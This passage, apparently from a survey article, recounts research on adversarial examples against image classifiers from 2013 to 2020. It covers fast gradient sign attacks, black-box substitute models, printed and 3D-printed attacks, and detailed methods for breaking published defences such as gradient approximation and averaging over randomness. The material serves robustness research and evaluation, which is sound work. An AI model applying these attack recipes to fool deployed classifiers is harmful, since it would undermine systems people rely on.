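$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\eta_i g_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$$

The gradient *g* now takes the place of the weights. To raise the cost of the correct label *y* as much as possible, the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of the sign of *g*ᵢ:

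$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per picture, where Szegedy and colleagues had needed a full search.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. The deep network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. In one example, GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, misclassified a picture after a step of 0.007, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

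The linear view also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a change matters more than its exact endpoint, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks that learn similar weights will share them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that once they had moved an image far enough in the right direction, the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range of step sizes. They also compared a deep network's mistakes with those of two simpler classifiers. Where both models were wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linear behaviour did not explain every shared mistake.

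Averaging the predictions of several networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all of them and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

### Attacks on models hosted by companies

All these attacks used the gradient of either the target model or another model trained on a large set of labelled data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attack could work without either. The attacker could send pictures to the target model but saw only the label it returned for each one.

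The attacker starts with about a hundred pictures of the kind the target classifies, sends them to the target for labelling and trains a substitute model on the labelled pictures. The substitute's gradient shows in which direction its score for each picture's label changes fastest, and the attacker makes a copy of each picture, moved a little way in that direction. These copies tend to show where the target switches from one label to another. The attacker sends them to the target for labelling, adds them to the collection and trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds. Finally, the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and sends the resulting pictures to the target.

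The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers. It classified 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly but misclassified 84.24% of those altered with a step of 0.3. The researchers repeated the attack with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The resulting substitute was right on only 67% of ordinary digits, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A substitute's accuracy evidently matters less than how closely the boundaries between its classes match the target's.

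Models hosted by Amazon and Google were both about 92% accurate on ordinary digits, but they misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of altered digits, respectively, after an attacker used 800 queries to build a substitute model. Lowd and Meek's spammers had needed more than 3,000 test messages to find their first good words. The attacker also has to make the 800 queries only once, because the same substitute works for new pictures.

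These figures come from models that Papernot and colleagues had set up for the test, not from the companies' own products. They had opened accounts, uploaded the MNIST training images and let each service train a model automatically. The black-box test was genuine, since they did not know what was inside the models, but nobody depended on those models. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts the Google service used here, which customers trained on their own data, with the ready-made Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The digits were also an easy case for an attacker, because they stay readable after large changes. The same step of 0.3 succeeded 64% to 69% of the time on colour pictures of traffic signs, against a target that the researchers had trained themselves.

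### Printed photographs

Papernot and colleagues could send exact pixel values to their targets, which an attacker facing a camera cannot do. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. The researchers altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a Google classifier whose parameters they knew, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. A program cropped each picture out of the photograph and passed it to the classifier. The researchers took the photographs by hand in ordinary indoor light and made no attempt to help the alterations survive.

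They compared the fast gradient sign method with two methods that take many small steps. The "basic" method moves the picture away from the correct label, and the "least likely" method moves it towards the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. The table shows accuracy when no pixel value could change by more than 16 of 255 levels. Each row uses 102 randomly chosen photographs, so chance could shift most of these figures by eight to ten percentage points.

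| Attack | Unaltered files | Altered files | Photos of unaltered prints | Photos of altered prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Repeated steps, basic | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that its repeated steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photographing destroy. In separate tests, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on any of the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80% or 90% of the examples made with repeated steps from fooling the classifier.

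Because attackers can often choose which picture to use, the researchers also picked pictures that Inception classified confidently and correctly before the alteration, and confidently but incorrectly after it. Accuracy on photographs of these altered prints fell to 5.1% with the fast method, but was 87.5% with the least likely label method. The researchers also showed some of their prints to a phone app with a different classifier, and the app misclassified them, but they did not measure a success rate.

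Later results suggest that whether an attack still works after printing depends on the equipment or on whether the attack was designed for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with six images, in which ordinary attacks stopped working once the images were printed. Attacks designed to account for printing and photographing often reduced accuracy to zero. Six images are too few to overturn the earlier figures, but the result casts doubt on how far those figures apply to other printers and cameras.

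An attacker can also plan for changes in viewpoint. The method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) searches for a surface pattern that works across many simulated angles, lighting conditions and kinds of camera noise. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with such patterns. A classifier labelled the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso, though it had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both every time.

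### Fragile patterns that really predict

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" and proposed an alternative. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) later proposed that the main cause lay in the data.

They define a feature as any function *φ* that computes a number from a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

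$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot\varphi(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho>0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\cdot\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is fragile (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust"). It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it. Suppose a faint pattern spread over 3,072 values agrees with the label by 0.5 on average, and the attacker can shift it by 0.96, as in the earlier example. The attacker can then lower the average to −0.46, which makes the pattern point to the wrong class. The classifier still learns the pattern because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

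The two accounts are partly compatible, since many small changes can add up to reverse a fragile feature. They differ on why the classifier is sensitive in that direction. In the linear account, the cause is the kind of model, the attacker's change need not mean anything, and less linear models would help if engineers could train them. In the account of Ilyas and colleagues, the change contains real evidence for the wrong class, of a kind that people don't notice, and any accurate model may learn to use it unless its training discourages that.

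To separate these possibilities, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats.

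| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered by a fixed rule, such as every dog to "cat" | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more striking because the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them alone would have scored close to zero. The linear arithmetic gives no reason to expect either result, because it shows only how far a change can move one model's score, whether or not the change has anything to do with real cats.

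Transfer also fits this account, because networks trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This supports the account, although Goodfellow and colleagues had also attributed transfer to networks learning similar things.

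The strictest form of the linear explanation has since failed a direct test. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and under this explanation a picture and its adversarial example should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to count the pieces along a line between two pictures. It found that the picture and its adversarial example lay on different pieces, and that the line between them crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. A looser version may still hold, because the network's output can slope the same way across many pieces. But the printed-photograph experiments suggest that the slope changes. Repeating the attack step would gain nothing in a two-class linear model, yet on unprinted files with a limit of 4 levels, the basic repeated-step attack left 12.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the single step.

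Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example either. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy when the labels were assigned at random and 33.4% when they followed a fixed rule. With examples built not to transfer, it reached only 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

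Crawford and colleagues call this second kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained network. To estimate how common bugs are, they tested successful adversarial examples on four more networks trained the same way from different random starting points. If these networks hardly changed their outputs, the example counted as a bug. By their most generous cut-off, bugs made up 39.6% of the examples at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So fragile features seem to account for nearly all successful examples at 8/255, and bugs for a substantial share at the smaller limits. The shares depend on the cut-off and on the assumption that any example that transfers between networks exploits a feature of the data. The researchers expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

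The idea that the fault lies in the data has another difficulty. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, one trained on adversarial examples. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at 3/255 rose from 3.7% to 42.2%, but at 8/255 it was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for the robust network itself. According to them, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took such a gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a robust model. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using fragile features, which ordinary training could still extract from the cleaned pictures. If they are right, the training method has to change as well as the data.

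### Danger outside the laboratory

These experiments showed that a classifier can have high test accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, even against barely noticeable changes, but they didn't measure how often attackers would succeed against a system in use. Papernot and colleagues illustrated their paper with a stop sign that a network classified as a yield sign, and mentioned a car without failsafes. But they had altered the image file, so an attacker would have needed to change the picture inside the car's computer. Kurakin and colleagues used flat pages that filled much of the frame, photographed from almost straight ahead. A car's camera captures a sign from changing distances and angles, which gives the network many chances to classify it correctly.

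In other respects the tests understated what attackers could do. Kurakin and colleagues described their success rates as a lower bound, because an attacker who planned for the camera could do better. Real attackers also may not care whether the change is visible. Kurakin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames, which changed a few pixels by a large amount. They also mention a much simpler attack, holding up a photograph of the authorised user. An attacker who can get in that way doesn't need an adversarial example, and a defence against tiny pixel changes would not stop them.

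## 2016 to 2020: published defences broken by attacks designed for them

After 2013, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples. Most looked strong in the researchers' own tests but failed against attacks designed for them, usually within the limits the researchers had set for attackers. The tests were honest, but an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

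### Defensive distillation

One of the best-known early defences was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes how engineers train a network's last step. A network first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

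$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training picture. A 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "1". The defender then trains a second network on these probabilities at the same high temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it. The researchers expected the second network to react less sharply to small changes in a picture.

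In tests by Papernot and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attributed the drop to the gradients that the attack followed, which had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

Eight months later, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the attack's failure to the softmax function. Distillation makes the logits very large. Suppose there are two classes and the defender trains at a temperature of 20. If the logits differ by 2 after being divided by 20, the inputs to the softmax differ by 40 once the temperature returns to 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Raising the difference from 2 to 40 reduces 1 − *p* from 0.12 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a computer working at ordinary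 precision rounds *p* to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero.

The network's answer depends only on which logit is larger, so dividing both by 20 doesn't change the answer or make any picture harder to alter, but it gives the attacker a usable gradient again. Carlini and Wagner reduced the logits in this way, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and made the network give the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images. On average, they changed 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784.

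### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The two researchers followed this with three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which also defeated distillation. One attack keeps the number of altered pixels small, one the straight-line distance, and one the largest change to any pixel. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label *t*, but they replaced the usual loss with a difference between logits:

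$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

The difference is positive while some other class is ahead of *t* and negative once *t* leads. When the lead reaches κ, the second term stops falling, and the search only reduces the size of the change. The constant *c* again sets the balance, but here a larger value gives more weight to getting the label *t* than to keeping the change small. The attack searches for the best value of *c* by binary search.

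Because the formula uses the logits directly, its gradient does not shrink to almost nothing when the network is confident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the gradient of the usual loss can be as large as 1 when a network is undecided and 10⁻⁵ or less when it is confident. The gradient of the logit difference tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

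In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) thinks the most important choice was to use gradient descent, which engineers already used for training. Other researchers were inventing clever rules for picking pixels. These worked on undefended networks, but when one failed on a defended network, it was hard to tell whether the defence was good or the attack was faulty. Carlini now thinks his own attack was also too complicated. It ran for 10,000 steps with twenty rounds of search for the constant, and each refinement improved it by only about 5%. Most researchers later preferred projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the picture back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step leaves it.

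### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detection methods. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had then faced an adaptive attack. Some of the ten detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know a detector existed. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that the 2017 study had included this case only to show how weak those detectors were, and asked researchers to stop citing the study as a reason to test against uninformed attackers.

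A detector from 2019 shows why this kind of test misleads. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that either make the network abnormally confident or lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a little random noise changes the answer. The detector looked for both signs and caught 71.4% of adversarial examples in its original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each attacked picture until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, so the network was about as confident as it would be on an ordinary picture. After they also made the attacked pictures resistant to noise, the detector caught none of them.

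### Rounding the input

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient without removing the errors. Defensive distillation did this by accident, and is given as an example in a 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The effect is easier to see in a model that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture.

Suppose a picture has three pixels, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are their rounded values. The model computes 2*r*₁ − 3*r*₂ + *r*₃ + 0.1 and outputs "cat" if the result is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.08.

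| | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.52, 0.48, 0.61 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 (cat) |
| After a step along the true gradient | 0.52, 0.48, 0.61 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 (cat) |
| After a step that ignores the rounding | 0.44, 0.56, 0.53 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.4 (not cat) |

If the attacker changes any pixel by 0.01, the rounded values stay the same and so does the score. The true gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it never changes the picture. The gradient is also zero for almost every other possible picture, since the score changes only where a pixel's rounded value changes. A researcher who ran only this attack would report that the model had withstood it.

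But rounding changes a pixel very little. Over a longer stretch, the rounded value rises as fast as the pixel does, in jumps of a tenth. The attacker can therefore compute the score with the rounding in place, then treat the rounding as the identity (a function that returns its input unchanged) when working out the gradient. With *g* for the rounding and *f* for the rest of the model, this means

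$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the example, this gives the weights 2, −3 and 1, so the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. The score becomes −0.4, although no pixel has changed by more than the permitted 0.08. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It replaces any step that has no useful gradient with a similar step that has one, but only when calculating the gradient. When they also used the replacement to calculate the model's answer, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. Because the gradient is inexact, the attack usually needs more iterations than it would with an exact one. Its success also depends on how closely the replacement matches the original step, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against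 using the method on arbitrary functions.

### Averaging over randomness

Other defences change the picture or the network at random each time they classify something. An attacker can still calculate a gradient, but it fits only one random draw, and the next draw may need a different change. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to calculate the gradient for several draws *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and follow the average:

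$$\text{average gradient}=\frac{\nabla_x f(x,r_1)+\nabla_x f(x,r_2)+\dots+\nabla_x f(x,r_n)}{n}$$

Here *f*(*x*, *r*) is the model's score for the picture *x* under the draw *r*.

Suppose raising a certain pixel's value increases the score by 1 unit on average, but the effect varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3. Assuming a normal distribution, the effect measured from a single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The average of 40 draws has a standard deviation of 0.47 and has the wrong sign less than 2% of the time.

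When a defence changes each picture at random, the number of possible changes hardly matters, because the attacker needs only a sample of them. One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied enlarged each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the defence's designers considered an attack on so many "computationally impossible". Their strongest test attack used a small, fixed set of combinations and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations throughout their attack and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted a success only if the altered picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

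### The defences at ICLR 2018

That defence came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences there that claimed, without a mathematical guarantee, to be robust against a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. The table shows four for which both figures are available.

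| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros (thermometer encoding) | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Moving the picture towards more probable ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces the picture with a similar one from an image generator. The attack worked on 45% of MNIST digits. The two defences that held up both trained the network on adversarial examples, and one of them had a claimed accuracy of only 16%.

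The thermometer encoding paper also combined the encoding with training of this kind and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than such training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a strong one. The paper's own results contained a clue that the attack was weak. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defended network left it at 80%, even though an attacker who knows more should do at least as well.

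### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried harder

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences to see whether this had helped. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini counts only three of the thirteen papers that had not attempted an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences. Twelve of the teams that proposed them confirmed the results, and the remaining team did not reply. The defences were chosen to cover different ideas, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail.

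The table gives six cases on CIFAR-10. The limit was about 8/255 per pixel, except for the varied ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | 48.4% | 0% |
| Random deletion and repair of pixels (ME-Net) | 35% | 15% |
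| One detector for each class | 55% | 37% |
| Mixing the picture with others (Mixup Inference) | about 57% | 43.9% |

Although the figures at the bottom of the table look less dramatic, Mixup Inference added almost nothing, since its network reached 42.5% without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that ME-Net's training on damaged and repaired pictures did make the network slightly more robust, though much less than originally reported.

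The designers' adaptive attacks failed for several reasons. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. For Mixup Inference, a randomised defence, the designers ran several ineffective attacks and averaged the altered pictures. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in the attack itself, so each step accounted for it.

In other cases the designers tested their defence with an attack that had the wrong objective. The defence with one detector per class accepts a picture only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high enough score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. It could do this by raising all the scores equally, without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score above the others. They had expected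 this defence to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

Complicated attacks were hard to check. Another detector rejected pictures that were too sensitive to noise or too far from the boundary between classes. Its designers tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one formula, and their program left out a standard operation, taking the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original picture, halving the search range at each try, until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to zero, and the detector flagged none of the altered pictures.

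The defence at the top of the table masked gradients on purpose. Small changes to a picture switched different parts of the network on and off, so the gradient at one point was useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the picture and used the result to find changes that fooled the network. Attackers use similar averaging against defences that involve randomness.

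Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attacks designed for a specific defence cannot be fully automated. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks published the same year, was tested on four of the same defences and only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely.

### Combining attacks for each picture

The ensemble in the table was originally tested with only ten steps of PGD and similar attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, its accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture from different starting points. More steps made no further difference.

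They then tried a different kind of attack on the pictures that were left. PGD starts near the original picture and moves outwards. The new attack started from a heavily altered picture that the network already misclassified, and moved along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and to zero when the attack was repeated a few times.

This works because attacks can fail on different pictures. Suppose two attacks each leave 40% accuracy on a set of five.

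| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Whichever works | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% |

A real attacker can try both and keep the one that works. If *c*(*a*, *x*) is 1 when the model still answers correctly after attack *a* on picture *x*, and 0 otherwise, then

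$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\,c(a,x)\ \le\ \min_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}c(a,x)$$

The left side is the result for an attacker who can use every attack, and the right side is the result of the best single attack. Papers that report each attack separately give only the right side. If both attacks had failed on the same two pictures, the two sides would be equal at 40%. According to Carlini and colleagues, the difference is often small in practice, but reporting the left side takes no extra work once the attacks have run. Adding an attack that closely resembles another helps little. For example, PGD and the basic method of Kurakin and colleagues differ mainly in their starting point, so they tend to fail on the same pictures.

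### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines in 2019 because most new defences were still failing soon after publication. Much of their advice concerns results that a properly working attack could not produce.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| One large step succeeds more often than many small ones | An attack with many steps can do anything a single step can, so it has probably got stuck |
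| A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget still allows every smaller change |
| Accuracy stays above guessing when the budget is very large | With a change of 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | The gradient adds information, so it must be misleading |
| Examples made on another model work better than direct attacks | The attacker who knows the target could have used the same examples |
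| Random changes succeed where the attack fails | A search with a direction should find what a blind one finds |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The attack stopped before it had finished |
| The attack fails even with the defence's randomness switched off | The randomness cannot be what stopped it |

The error-correcting defence showed one of these signs in its original evaluation. The paper reported that accuracy fell as the budget grew and presented this as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can make all the pictures identical and guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a numerically unstable combination of operations in the code. They removed these operations, used the logit difference from the Carlini and Wagner attack, and targeted every wrong class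 several times.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also remove the defence and check that their attack then works. If the undefended model still looks robust, something other than the defence is blocking the attack. Other items, such as publishing the code and the trained model, make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes. Carlini and colleagues report that, for the ICLR study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

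They warn against treating the guidelines as a test to pass. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not. The signs can reveal a bad evaluation, but their absence doesn't show that it is good. Tramèr and colleagues argue that stopping a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a defence is strong, because for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

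### Why authors and reviewers miss the failures

Carlini found it worrying that the defences of 2020 failed in much the same way as those of 2018. Many of the papers wrongly argued, at length, that their results did not come from masked gradients. He gives three reasons why such papers keep appearing. Attacking a defence properly is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Too few reviewers can judge whether a defence has been attacked properly. Each of the three largest conferences was also receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so by chance a few would reach only reviewers without the experience to judge them.

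His other reason is that researchers have little incentive to break their own defences. If they succeed after six months' work on a defence, they have nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of planning a bad evaluation, but strong attacks take time, and it is hard to find that time when no one demands it and a successful attack would mean the project had failed.

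Reviewers have not always encouraged researchers who attack other people's defences. The first conference to receive Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* rejected it, and the reviewers found "no real insights" in it. Carlini reports that by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. In 2019, still only about one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones, according to Carlini and colleagues.

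### The complaint about unnamed attacks

Some researchers think reviewers have since become too suspicious. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, write that so many defences have been broken that reviewers now expect near perfection. Reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that authors have not attacked their own defence hard enough. If the reviewer does not name a missing attack, the authors cannot answer by showing that they tried it, and the review period is usually too short for new experiments. Eykholt and colleagues believe this discourages people from working on defences at all, and add that reviewers accept papers on attacks much more readily.

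Robustness is a negative goal, so a defence that has survived the known attacks may still fail. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all passed review at leading conferences, including the one the team had expected to hold. A reviewer therefore has good reason to doubt a new defence even without finding a flaw in it.

But a general doubt of this kind applies equally to good and bad defences, so it cannot help a conference choose between them. The 2019 guidelines, written for reviewers as well as authors, help reviewers ask specific questions, such as what happens when the attack runs for twice as many steps, or whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing when large perturbations are allowed. Authors can often answer these with their existing code. Reviewers should also keep to the stated threat model, as attackers have to, and present any objection that depends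 on a larger change as a doubt about the defence's usefulness.

Carlini himself shares part of the complaint. He knows of good papers that claimed robustness only against a limited attacker and could not get accepted. Reviewers wanted high accuracy under every threat model, and he thinks any paper that claims this is wrong. He would prefer reviewers to accept modest claims that are correct.

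## 2018 to 2025: the dispute over which attackers to defend against

Most of the broken defences had faced the same kind of attacker, who received a picture from the test set, could change each pixel slightly, and usually knew everything about the model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody had connected this attacker to a real security problem. They found the same assumptions about the attacker in well over fifty papers, many of which gave security as their reason for studying defences. Goodfellow was one of the five authors, although he disagreed with part of the argument.

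### From indistinguishable changes to unconstrained inputs

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they may submit to a model and looked for a real system that each kind of attacker would want to fool.

| What the attacker may submit | Security example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that no person can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that evades copyright detection |
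| Any input that looks or sounds normal to people nearby | A television advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries certain content or does a certain job | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | Something that unlocks a stolen phone with face recognition |

The person streaming the boxing match has to start from the original footage but does not need to hide the changes, because viewers who want to avoid the fee will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. People already evade copyright detection with visible changes, for example by filming a television screen. A spammer has more freedom and can design a new advertisement from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

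Many attackers would benefit from a less visible change, because they could deny the attack more easily or keep using it longer. But if no invisible change works, they can try a visible one. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the change had to be indistinguishable. They also point out that the usual norms measure visibility badly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it counts as a large change under any of these norms.

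### Knocking over the stop sign

The most common example in papers on small changes was a stop sign, altered so that a self-driving car would not recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker who wants a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car has to drive safely when a sign is missing, whether or not anyone attacks its classifier.

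They apply the same reasoning to a driver who alters a number plate to fool traffic cameras. The driver could instead use a clear spray meant to make the plate unreadable in photographs, which would also work if a person checked the photographs.

The argument is weaker when the attacker wants the attack to last. Someone will probably report a fallen sign, while a sign with a few odd stickers may stay up for months. But stickers are visible too, so even this attacker does not need an indistinguishable change.

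An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until one fails, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier. If accuracy falls from 95% to 87%, the average number of pictures the attacker needs falls from 20 to about 8. They illustrated the attack with pictures that had fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who posted these pictures presumably had no special expertise.

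Goodfellow disagreed about the test set attack. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in most undefended models in a single step, even though almost none of all possible pictures cause such errors. He suggested choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. Based on the accuracy figures reported at the time, one defence was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from the kind of attacker it was built for.

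### Attackers without gradients

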